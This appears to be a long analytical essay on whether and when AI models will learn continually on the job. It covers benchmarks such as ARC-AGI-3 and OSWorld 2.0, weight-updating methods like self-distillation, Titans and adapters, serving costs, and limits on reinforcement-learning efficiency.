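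The exam includes one comparison, between agents that got a single attempt at each assignment and agents that got detailed feedback after a failure and could try once more. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and a second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. That gain is small, and it mostly reflects agents correcting work they had just handed in, whereas Patel's complaint was about whether a correction would still affect different work much later.

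### ARC-AGI-3 and the speed of learning

The most striking evidence for fast learning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. It puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments, where the system must work out by trial and error how things work and what the goal is. Asawa and colleagues describe it as a test of how well a system picks up skills within one environment. People can solve all the environments.

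When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for the model of that name. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

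Only the 62.7% is comparable with the scores of other companies' models, and the foundation treats it that way. The difference between the two figures does not measure progress, but it is very relevant to Lambert's argument. The weights were the same in both tests, and the software that decided what the model kept in its context accounted for 37 percentage points. In June 2025 it was reasonable to think that a model with frozen weights could not work out a strange new environment by practising in it, but by September 2026 one had done so almost every time.

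Patel's editor has to apply feedback months after receiving it, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure. The benchmark's environments give quick and consistent feedback, and a system can use what it learns while that is still in its context. Suppose the host tells the editor in February never to open an episode with a joke about a guest's employer, because a guest once complained. In July a new guest tells a funny one. To keep it out of the opening, an AI system must have saved the February instruction along with the reason, kept it through months of summaries, found it when the transcript contains none of the same words, and recognised that it applies. A near-perfect score on learning a game in one sitting is good evidence of the last of those abilities but hardly any evidence of the other three.

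## How close are models whose weights change with use?

If the host's February instruction were part of the editing model's weights, the model wouldn't need a search to find it again in July. Researchers can now teach small models new skills with much less damage to their old skills than ordinary fine-tuning causes. But most published tests train models far smaller than the leading ones on two or three new subjects in a row, and none resembles six months in one job.

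### How a new lesson damages an old one

Suppose a toy model scores podcast clips with two weights, both 0.5. It adds the first if the clip contains a joke and the second if the clip is shorter than a minute. The model has already learned its first task, to give short jokes a score of 1. Its new task is to give long jokes a score of 0, but they currently score 0.5.

Training measures the error as (score − target)², which is 0.25 for a long joke, then computes the gradient, which is how fast the error grows as each weight increases. The gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1 for the joke weight and 0 for the length weight, because long clips don't use the length weight. With a step size of 0.25, training lowers the joke weight from 0.5 to 0.25. Long jokes now score 0.25, which is better, but short jokes score 0.75, which is worse. More steps bring the joke weight to almost 0. By then the model does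 the new task almost perfectly, but short jokes score only about 0.5.

The model could do both tasks with a joke weight of 0 and a length weight of 1. Training doesn't find this solution because the new examples contain no short clips, so nothing pushes the length weight up. A real model has billions of weights, many of which contribute to several abilities, but the damage has the same cause.

Rehearsal, which mixes some short jokes back into the training, would lead the toy model to the solution that works for both tasks. Elastic weight consolidation instead penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. If the penalty here were the squared change in the joke weight, training would stop at 0.25, when the model had half learned the new task and half forgotten the old one.

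Forgetting may be manageable for a developer with the old data and a large budget. Hou and colleagues describe work by Ibrahim's team, which mixed a little of the original text into the new material and adjusted the size of the training steps. Models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned the new text with almost no forgetting. Luo's team, however, found that successive rounds of fine-tuning damaged knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and that the damage got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. Zheng's team found that part of such losses is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the old kind of task. Freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this kind of loss.

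An AI editor would be a harder case because it would need frequent small updates to its weights from one workplace's material, and nobody would supervise each update.

### Moving a lesson from the context window into the weights

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a model's quick learning in context to make up for its slow learning in training. The same model acts as both teacher and student. At the video company, it would work like this:

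1. The student gets a raw transcript and writes its own edit.
2. The teacher gets the same transcript along with the human editor's version. At each point in the student's edit, it calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next token.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. After enough of this practice, the student should edit new transcripts better without seeing an example.

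The quantity that training reduces is

loss = average of log [P(answer | task) ÷ P(answer | task, example)],

where the average is over answers that the student writes. The loss is zero if seeing the example makes no difference to what the model would do. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results by measuring the same difference from the teacher's side.) Researchers call this on-policy training, because the model learns from its own attempts.

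Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the exact words of a human-written example, including choices irrelevant to the lesson. Self-distillation instead trains the model to imitate what it would write itself after seeing the example, which should cause fewer irrelevant changes to the weights. In one test, the output of the teacher (the model that had seen the example) differed from the original model's by a little over half as much as a fine-tuned model's did.

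The main experiments used the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, a freely available model. It learned to answer chemistry questions, choose software tools and reason about medical cases, one after another. With self-distillation it kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined once training moved on to the next.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried to teach the model new facts, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened after its original training. Some of the test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025.

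| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Frozen model, given the right article each time | 91% | 100% |

The last row shows that changing the weights worked no better than giving the model a good note. But the frozen model always received the right article, so it did not have to do the search, the step where an AI editor would most likely fail in July. The trained model answered 98% of the indirect questions correctly without being given an article.

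Self-distillation could also suit company archives, which usually contain finished work without the reasoning behind it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a reasoning model that started with 31.2% accuracy on medical questions. Fine-tuning it on answers alone lowered its accuracy to 23.5%, while self-distillation on the same answers raised it to 43.7%.

The benefit of self-distillation seems to grow with model size. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at learning from context. If the trend continues, the method should work better on leading models than on any model they tested. It needed about 2.5 times as much computing as fine-tuning and took four times as long, which a developer could easily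 accept for a valuable skill.

Some loss of older abilities remained, though, and small losses could add up over a long job. If each nightly update erased 0.5% of a model's remaining earlier abilities, about 52% would be left after 130 working days (0.995¹³⁰). A test with three skills is too short to detect such a gradual loss.

The training material was also much cleaner than what most workplaces provide. The model learned from expert answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy material, such as user conversations, to future work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method in which the teacher sees feedback such as error messages, but not the correct answer. That could work well for code, but a client who says a video "feels off" provides much less information than an error message.

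Self-distillation can teach a model only what it can grasp from its context, so it may not answer Byrnes's argument that a frozen model couldn't learn linear algebra from textbooks. The model might get round this limit by training on the first chapter, then using its new weights to read the second. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and they found that the method had difficulty making fundamental changes to how a model works.

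### Networks that change as they read

Self-distillation takes place in separate training sessions. Google researchers have tried to build networks that change some of their own weights as they read. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small memory network to a model. The main network stays fixed in use, while the memory changes more when the text is surprising. Its update rule is

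S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)
M_t = M_{t−1} + S_t,

where M is the memory's weights, x_t is the latest piece of text, and ℓ is the memory's error in recalling what that text should be associated with. A large gradient ∇ℓ means that the memory predicted badly, which is what the method counts as surprise. The factor θ sets how strongly new surprise changes the memory, and η sets how much earlier surprise carries over, so that the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. Old contents gradually decay to make room.

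The memory has a fixed size, so it doesn't grow with every token as the key-value cache does. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans can handle more than two million tokens. The largest Titans model tested had 760 million weights, according to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. The tests included finding facts in long texts and predicting time series. They show that Titans could handle long inputs with fewer computing resources than a long context window needs, but they are weak evidence that it could learn a job.

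An independent test of Titans was disappointing. Google had published no code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the system from its description in *Titans Revisited*. The memory usually helped. On a film-recommendation task, it raised one measure of ranking quality from 0.34 to 0.43. But when they trained a model on part of a news collection, froze the main network and let only the memory keep learning, the model's scores changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 rounds and then slowly fell. They suspect that the frozen network kept encoding text in a way that no longer suited the changing memory. Their models were small and read the text in short pieces, so a larger version might do better.

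Google's next design lets much more of the network change. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nested Learning* that a standard model updates its record of the context with every token but never updates its weights in use. They add a chain of blocks that update at different rates between these extremes. For example, one block might change every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they have stored, while the slow ones keep it for longer. When a fast block loses something, the network may recover part of it from a slower one.

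Hope, a model whose weights change with use, was trained from scratch with up to 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 58.0 on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for a standard model of the same size. The standard model was better at retrieving details from a text, scoring 67.3 to Hope's 41.9 on one such test.

Another experiment is more relevant to forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues modified Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights so that some of their blocks could change during use, then trained them on another 15 billion tokens. They taught a modified model two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that learned both languages from its context window lost most of its gains. A modified model with three extra levels of memory translated almost as well as a model that had learned each language separately.

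Two languages are still very few. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work was not a breakthrough and that it probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He objected that people still had to give the model neatly packaged data, whereas a person at work also has to notice what there is to learn. When an investor asked Behrouz how far the results went towards full continual learning, Behrouz answered that they might be enough, "but I doubt that".

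The same group presented a further step in October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, a model in the new system works for a while, then stops taking input in a phase the researchers call sleep. It first moves what its fast memory has picked up into previously unused sets of weights, so that new facts don't overwrite old ones. Then it "dreams", generating practice examples and training on the best of them. As the model learned one unfamiliar language after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell.

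This is close to what Karpathy imagined a year earlier. He worried that a model's own practice material would be too repetitive. Google's system is designed to prevent this by routing examples at random through parts of the network that specialise in different subjects, then filtering out the less useful results. That could produce more variety, but success at languages and mathematics doesn't show that a model can generate good practice material for editing interviews. Search Engine Journal also notes that people still set the training rules, so claims that the model improves itself without supervision are wrong.

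### Changing only a few weights

Another way to protect old abilities is to leave nearly all the weights alone. Low-rank adaptation does this with small add-ons called adapters. Suppose one layer of a model uses a grid of 8,192 × 8,192 weights, about 67 million in total. A rank-16 adapter adds two thin grids, 8,192 × 16 and 16 × 8,192, with about 262,000 weights between them, or 0.4% of the original number. The layer's output is then

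output = W × input + B × (A × input),

where W is the frozen grid, and A and B are the trained ones. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the company can undo a bad update. But an adapter can still forget its own first lesson when it learns a second.

The number of weights in an adapter is unlikely to limit what it can learn. On a model with 70 billion weights, adapters of this size would have about 270 million. The earlier estimate put six months of the host's corrections at about 330,000 tokens, so the adapters would have more than 800 weights for every token. It's less clear whether such a restricted change can teach a model to recognize when a clip is too slow.

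In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). But Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* explains that Astra was repairing a known fault. The large gain probably came from unblocking an ability the small model already had, which is much easier than adding a new one. The models that Astra edited were also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

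The Rio Times mainly covers a paper from the same month, in which a 27-billion-weight model edited its own weights. In each session, the model received graded answers to practice problems and could test up to 20 edits before submitting one or withdrawing. It submitted three edits in eight sessions under the second version of the procedure. The best raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the edits did not accumulate. The three smaller versions of the model either made no edits or made edits that broke them. The paper had not been peer reviewed.

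None of these methods has a published test on a model the size of the leading ones.

| Method | Largest model in these tests | What it learned or changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-distillation | 14 billion weights | Chemistry questions (three skills in a row at 7 billion) |
| Titans | 760 million | Contents of long texts |
| Hope | 1.3 billion from scratch, 8 billion adapted | Two languages in a row, categories of text |
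| Sleep | 8 billion, for mathematics | Languages, facts, mathematics |
| Editing its own weights | 27 billion | Mathematics, with no accumulation |

Transformer cites an estimate that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a trillion weights, about 37 times as many as the largest model in the table. AI companies may have done bigger experiments without publishing them. The published evidence is mixed on whether size will help. Larger models learn better from context, which self-distillation depends on, but Luo's team found that larger models forgot more.

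### One model for everyone or one for each employer

Cursor regularly retrains its Tab model on users' choices, which works well partly because the feedback is quick and extremely plentiful. With over 400 million requests a day, Cursor gets about 20 million times as many judgements as an AI editor that receives 20 corrections a day. Retraining also improves the model for programmers who have never given feedback.

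But a model trained on all its users' feedback has trouble when they want different things. Suppose 60% of podcast hosts like short introductions and 40% like long ones. If the model can't tell the hosts apart, it will learn to favour short introductions, and more feedback won't fix this for the other 40%. The model needs information specific to each host, either in notes or in separate weights for that host. A company might sensibly use shared training to make the model better at applying notes, and keep the details about each host in the notes.

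Cursor's retraining is good evidence that a company can update a model often without ruining it, but not that a model can learn one employer's job.

The start-up Engram is trying to do the second. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, describe training a separate model for each team on the team's documents and its conversations with AI agents. They mostly use adapters. They name Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey as partners. Lin says one big model can't absorb everything people want it to learn, because much of it is private or conflicts with what others want.

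Biderman also claims a large saving in running costs. He says a trained model can use 100 tokens to answer a question about a team's priorities, which are often spread over many documents, while a leading model would use 100,000 tokens searching and rereading. These are a seller's claims about its own product, and they concern knowledge of a company more than skill at a job. An employee who knows every project in the company can still be a poor editor. Engram needs access to a model's weights, so it works most easily with open models, while many customers will want the best closed ones.

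AI companies could combine what separate copies have learned, but Dwarkesh Podcast says that merging many customers' versions into one model may be harder than updating one customer's version. Its August essay also predicts a struggle over customers' data. AI companies might offer discounts to customers who let them train on their work, and withhold their best models from those who don't. A law firm would have good reasons not to share its work, and models would then learn more slowly in law than in jobs with fewer secrets.

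### What private weights cost to run

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory and then calculate with them. Fetching is slow, but once a weight has arrived, the chip can use it for every request in the current batch, so large batches are more efficient. Patel estimated that an efficient batch for a model like DeepSeek V3 would contain more than 2,400 sequences.

Someone with a private set of weights can't share the work of fetching them with other users. The penalty is less than 2,400 times because DeepSeek V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, so a single request fetches only about an eighteenth of them. Dividing 2,400 by 18 gives about 130, which is consistent with Patel's estimate of 100 times or more.

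Adapters reduce the problem because all users can still share the large frozen grids. The server calculates W × input for the whole batch and then adds each customer's small correction. The table below shows how much weight data the server would have to fetch to add one token to each of 2,400 sequences, for a simple model that uses all its weights for every token. Amounts are in full copies of the model, and each adapter is 0.4% of that size.

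| Arrangement | Copies' worth of weights fetched |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone shares one model | 1 |
| 100 companies with 24 sequences each, each with its own adapter | 1.4 |
| 2,400 individuals, each with an adapter | 10.4 |
| 100 companies, each with its own full weights | 100 |
| 2,400 individuals, each with full weights | 2,400 |

These figures leave out the calculation itself and the work of switching between adapters, so they aren't prices. But they show why Engram might start with teams, and why a private adapter could be an ordinary business expense even where private full weights would be a luxury. Private full weights wouldn't be a luxury for a very large company, because its employees and agents could fill an efficient batch by themselves.

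Networks that change as they read have a similar problem. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that Titans would need a separate memory for each user, and that almost all of Hope's weights could differ between users. It predicts that the first applications will be updates that a company calculates in advance and shares among many customers.

If adapters can hold what an employee learns, serving costs are unlikely to delay automation by much. If learning the job requires changing all the weights, large employers could get AI that learns on the job years before small employers do, unless the price of computing falls quickly. A firm that pays an editor $60,000 a year might accept a hundredfold increase in its computing bill from $100 to $10,000, but not from $10,000 to $1 million.

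### The predictions so far

By early December 2026, enough time had passed to check some of the predictions about when AI systems would learn continually.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Probably wrong |
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | Solved within a year or two | Open until February 2028 |
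| Patel, December 2025 | AI companies release a limited version in 2026 | Right only on a loose definition |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level version takes another 5 to 10 years | Open until the 2030s |

People could disagree about what would fulfil Douglas's prediction, which Transformer reported. During 2026, systems with frozen weights got much better at learning within a session, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. But an employer would want lessons to last for months and carry over to different work, and neither the memory systems nor the weight-changing methods had been shown to do that. OpenAI was still delivering improvements by releasing new versions, such as Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, which *AI #196* mentioned in late November.

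Whether Patel was right about 2026 depends on what counts as a limited version of continual learning. In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, with a feature called active memory. *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (Griffin, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model can carry information across "days, weeks, months", so that users don't have to explain themselves again. This counts if continual learning only requires remembering. But a company could build such a feature from stored notes alone, and in his later essays Patel uses "continual learning" to mean changes to the weights. Cursor did change its model's weights, but for a narrow task and for all users at once. Google's sleep method is closer to what Patel meant, but it was research and not a product.

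Amodei was already optimistic in August 2025, when he said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". The self-distillation results partly support him, since they came from a fairly simple change to existing training methods and not from a new kind of network. Karpathy, who expects a longer wait for AI that can work like an employee, has also said the field is only "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. But even after a paper shows that a method works on a small model, making it reliable for thousands of employers could take several years.

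Companies might also be slow because they are working on other things. Biderman says leading companies put most of their money and talent into making a single model more capable, and treat continual learning more as a product feature. He has an interest in saying so, since his company specialises in continual learning. If he is right, the lack of a solution in 2026 is weaker evidence that the problem is hard, because a company could move more people and computing to it as soon as the returns from its other work began to fall.

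The results so far make a crude version by the end of 2027 more plausible than it looked in June 2025. They are much weaker evidence about Patel's longer forecast, because a system that learns like a good editor would have to decide for itself which of the host's remarks were worth learning from. In nearly all of these experiments, people made that choice before training began.

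## Are data and reliability tighter limits than learning?

An AI system would have to judge its own work well to pick out the remarks worth learning from, and Ryan Greenblatt thinks judging its own work is one of two abilities in which AI learning falls short of human learning. But in his comment under Patel's June 2025 essay, he also argued that something other than learning held AI back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, an AI working alone couldn't match what a person did in three hours, usually because it was bad at working independently or got confused. A skilled newcomer can do plenty of three-hour tasks in her first week, so lack of long experience doesn't explain most of those failures.

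Greenblatt's median for "things going crazy" was roughly 2032, so he and Patel disagreed more about causes than dates. He accepted that learning might be the real obstacle for Patel's podcast tools. But in general, he thought AI companies weren't trying complicated ways of learning from use because they could still make easier improvements elsewhere. If he was right, AI could take over a lot of office work before it learned well on the job, and a breakthrough in learning would change less than Patel expected.

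### What better practice would take

Greenblatt thinks reinforcement learning would resemble the way the video editor learns if models judged their own work better and learned more from each attempt. She watches her finished cut, notices that the middle drags, realizes she let one anecdote run too long, and trims the next one more.

A model that could judge its own edits would no longer need an automatic test, so it could practise on most office work. But its judgement would have to stay accurate while training pushed the model towards whatever scored well. Suppose a model makes 1,000 edits of an interview, 10 of them excellent. It recognises all 10, but also gives top marks to 1% of the other 990. It judges 99% of the edits correctly, but about half of the 20 or so it rewards are bad. Training then makes these bad edits more common in the next round.

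The other ability is sample efficiency. The editor learned from one dull video because she could tell which decision had made it dull. Karpathy complained that reinforcement learning rewards every step of a successful attempt alike, so the model needs many attempts before the useful decisions stand out. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, a widely used training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

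In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimated how much information a model gets from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 succeeded at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and Ord guessed that it generated around a million tokens on each. A pass or fail result provides at most one bit of information, and only when the two are equally likely, so the model gets at most about one bit for every million tokens it writes.

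Larger models learn more from the same data, but only up to a point. A standard formula for a language model's prediction error is

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no amount of either would remove. In the Chinchilla study, which DeepMind published in 2022, α was about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a developer splits a computing budget between size and data in the best way, the size term is about 82% as large as the data term (0.28 ÷ 0.34). An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can be 82% larger for the same total error. That lets D shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28), or about 8.5. Dwarkesh Podcast, which rounds this to ten, puts the human advantage at thousands to millions, so scaling up current models can't close the gap.

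The formula describes training from scratch, and a trained model already has a lot of knowledge to build on. But Patel points out that each new skill still takes examples from hundreds of experts, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

### Tasks that nobody can replay

More practice can compensate for low sample efficiency if developers can arrange it. In June 2026, Patel asked on Dwarkesh Podcast why models had improved more slowly at using a computer than at coding or mathematics, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item or submitted a tax form. Part of his answer was that a task must also be repeatable. A thousand agents can practise on copies of a software project, but they can't all try the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them.

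Developers can build copies of Amazon, Gmail or Slack for agents to practise on, but this takes a lot of human work. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build accurate copies by itself. He is more worried about tasks that can't be copied, such as building a business, winning court cases or helping a candidate win an election. The results of these tasks can be checked, but may take months or years to arrive. A lawyer who loses a case also can't rerun the trial with a different opening speech to see whether the speech was to blame.

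A developer could simulate the jury with other models. The agent would then learn to persuade those models, and the developer would have few real verdicts to test whether the same arguments worked on people. Patel concludes that in such fields AI has to learn from scarce, ambiguous experience, as people do. If he is right, the lack of data delays automation mainly because models learn so little from the data they get.

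### How good computer use has become

In June 2025, Patel gave reasons to expect slow progress on computer use. An agent might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, screenshots take more computing power to process than text, and the internet contains little material showing people operating software. He was arguing against Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who expected agents to be able to do someone's taxes reliably by the end of 2026.

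Agents now do well on short tasks. The original OSWorld benchmark has desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes, each graded pass or fail. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives scores of 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Dong's *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 also scored 83.4% on the original benchmark, but 75.7% on Dong's version, which checks more than 2,800 intermediate goals.

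*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, tests agents on 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, react to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines two scores for the benchmark. Binary accuracy counts only tasks the agent completes perfectly, while partial accuracy is the average score over all tasks, with credit for unfinished work.

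| Model | Benchmark | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Original OSWorld | 83.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OSWorld 2.0 | – | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0 | – | 72.6% |

The last two rows come from OpenAI, which claims in *GPT-6 Astra* to lead the field in computer use. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, so comparing it with Opus 4.8's 20.6% completion rate doesn't show that the success rate more than tripled. Astra's completion rate could be anywhere from zero, if it leaves something undone on every task, to 72.6%, if it finishes some tasks perfectly and makes no progress on the rest. Even the partial scores may not be strictly comparable with each other, because some systems can use only the mouse and keyboard while others, like *LongHorizon-Harness*, can also run commands.

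These results partly support Patel. Opus 4.8 could do most of the work on a long task but seldom finished it, and its completion rate fell towards zero on the longest tasks. An employer gets little from an expense claim that is 70% right. The benchmark's designers also had to build copies of 31 web services, partly to avoid the blocks on automated visitors that Patel described. A small group of trained annotators made about 90% of the tasks, which fits his claim that this work is laborious. Ellis (2026) reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents were still well behind people on long tasks in late November, so Douglas and Bricken were probably too optimistic.

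But *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the agents could operate the software well enough. They forgot the user's instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. These are not the mistakes Patel's reasons would lead us to expect. Neither more practice with the software nor six months with the same employer would fix them, since everything the agent needed was available during the task. In mid-2026, then, Greenblatt's explanation still fitted these failures better than a lack of on-the-job learning did.

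### A million times more training

Developers might also try to overcome low sample efficiency by spending much more on reinforcement learning. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated in October 2025 that they would need roughly 1,000,000 times as much computing for a gain comparable to one GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He reached this figure in three steps:

1. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show scores on a mathematics competition. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, the score rose from about 33% to 66%. When the finished model could reason for 100 times as long, it rose from about 20% to 80%. Matching this longer reasoning would therefore take 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much training.
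2. Two earlier studies had estimated that about 1,000 times as much computing during use is worth as much as 100 times as much during training.
3. Each GPT generation used about 100 times as much computing for its initial training as the one before. That is equivalent to 1,000 times as much reasoning, or three factors of ten. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, so the answer is 10⁶.

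Data from o3 supports the first step, since a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score on a similar test from about 26% to 88%. But the final figure depends heavily on the second step. If 100 times as much training were equivalent to only about 300 times as much reasoning (10^2.5), that figure would be 100,000. The charts also cover only one company's models on a few tests, and a gain in a test score is a rough proxy for a GPT generation.

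Ord's argument about cost is less sensitive to the exact number. Increasing reinforcement learning had been cheap because it started as a tiny part of training. If it makes up 1% of the initial training cost, using ten times as much adds only 9% to the total. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, using ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times as expensive ((1 + 10) ÷ 2). Ord thought developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold, and that another millionfold increase would be impossible for the foreseeable future. In October he expected room for one more cheap tenfold increase. The November version of his paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for an increase of 10 or 100 times.

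In his December 2025 essay, Patel used the estimate to argue against optimistic forecasts. He wrote that initial training had followed a regular trend over many orders of magnitude, but that no one had published a comparable trend for reinforcement learning.

Ord also predicted that most further gains from this kind of training would require models to reason for far longer, making each use much more expensive. OpenAI's results from 2026 don't fit this prediction well. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI says that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the lower-scoring GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

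These figures come from OpenAI, which sells Astra and credits it to advances in initial training as well as reinforcement learning, so we can't use them to check the millionfold estimate. They do give forecasters some reason not to treat the estimate as a limit on AI progress. Ord calculated what one method would require if its efficiency stayed the same, but companies can also improve the initial training, the practice tasks and the algorithms.

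### A thousand slow learners

Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Patel's December essay that forecasters should consider all the copies of a model together. Even if AI needs 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at something, a company could have tens of thousands of copies collecting it. In his scenario, the copies study their own records and talk to customers to identify skills they are bad at. They then build practice tasks, train on them and update the model, doing the equivalent of thousands of engineers' work. As a group, they could learn a new job faster than a person does, although each copy learns slowly.

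Suppose a person learns a job in six months and AI needs 1,000 times as much experience. One copy of the AI would take 500 years. A thousand copies that pooled everything they learned would take six months, and 20,000 copies would take about nine days. A job that thousands of companies offer in much the same form, such as processing refunds, might therefore be easy for AI to learn even if sample efficiency never improved.

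The calculation assumes that what one copy learns is useful to all the others. Suppose 80% of what the video editor learns applies to interviews in general and 20% only to this host. The copies can pool the general part, but only one of them works for the host. At the same rate of learning, that copy would need 100 years to learn the host-specific part alone. It could instead keep the host's corrections as notes, which a model can use after seeing them once. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strong for general skills, but learning firm-specific ones still depends on how well notes work or how much sample efficiency improves.

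Kokotajlo made an exception for tasks such as winning a war, because a company can't send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Building a business is a less clear case. An AI company with revenue in the tens of billions could afford to spend $100 million giving each of 1,000 copies $100,000 to start a shop. But it would have to wait a year or two to see which shops survived, and by then customers and competitors might have changed. Court cases are similar. There are many of them, but they are slow, and their outcomes depend on much besides the lawyer's choices.

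Pooling would also face the problems of merging many customers' versions of a model and persuading firms to share their data. Copies of the same model tend to approach a task in the same way, so 1,000 attempts by copies may contain much less information than attempts by 1,000 different people. Still, Kokotajlo's reply is a good reason not to convert a gap in sample efficiency directly into a delay. If AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, the delay could be anything from nothing to centuries, depending on how many copies can learn from the same kind of work.

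### Why long tasks need very low error rates

An employer usually wants work done properly much more than half the time, so the 50% time horizon can be misleading. METR also calculates the horizon at 80%. Its first estimates for three models from 2025 were:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes | 5.1 |
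| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a slightly shorter 80% horizon. The estimates have wide margins of error, but an employer who needed an 80% success rate may have gained nothing by choosing Claude Opus 4.5.

Part of the difference between the two horizons comes from small errors that build up over a long task. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes only 37% of such jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% a step, the worker completes 90%. If the worker stays at 99% but catches and fixes half of the errors in time, only 0.5% of the steps stay wrong, and 61% of the jobs succeed (0.995¹⁰⁰).

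So in this simple model, repairing half of the errors is as good as making half as many, and it doubles the number of steps the worker can complete at any given success rate. Agents should be able to achieve this, because *OSWorld 2.0* found that they spent under 7% of their effort on detecting and repairing their own mistakes.

But an agent that checks its work badly may gain nothing. Suppose it repairs half of its errors but also introduces errors into 0.5% of the steps that were right. About 1% of the steps are then wrong, as before, and the success rate is back at 37%. Better self-judgement, the first of Greenblatt's two abilities, would therefore improve reliability even if the agent remembered nothing from one job to the next.

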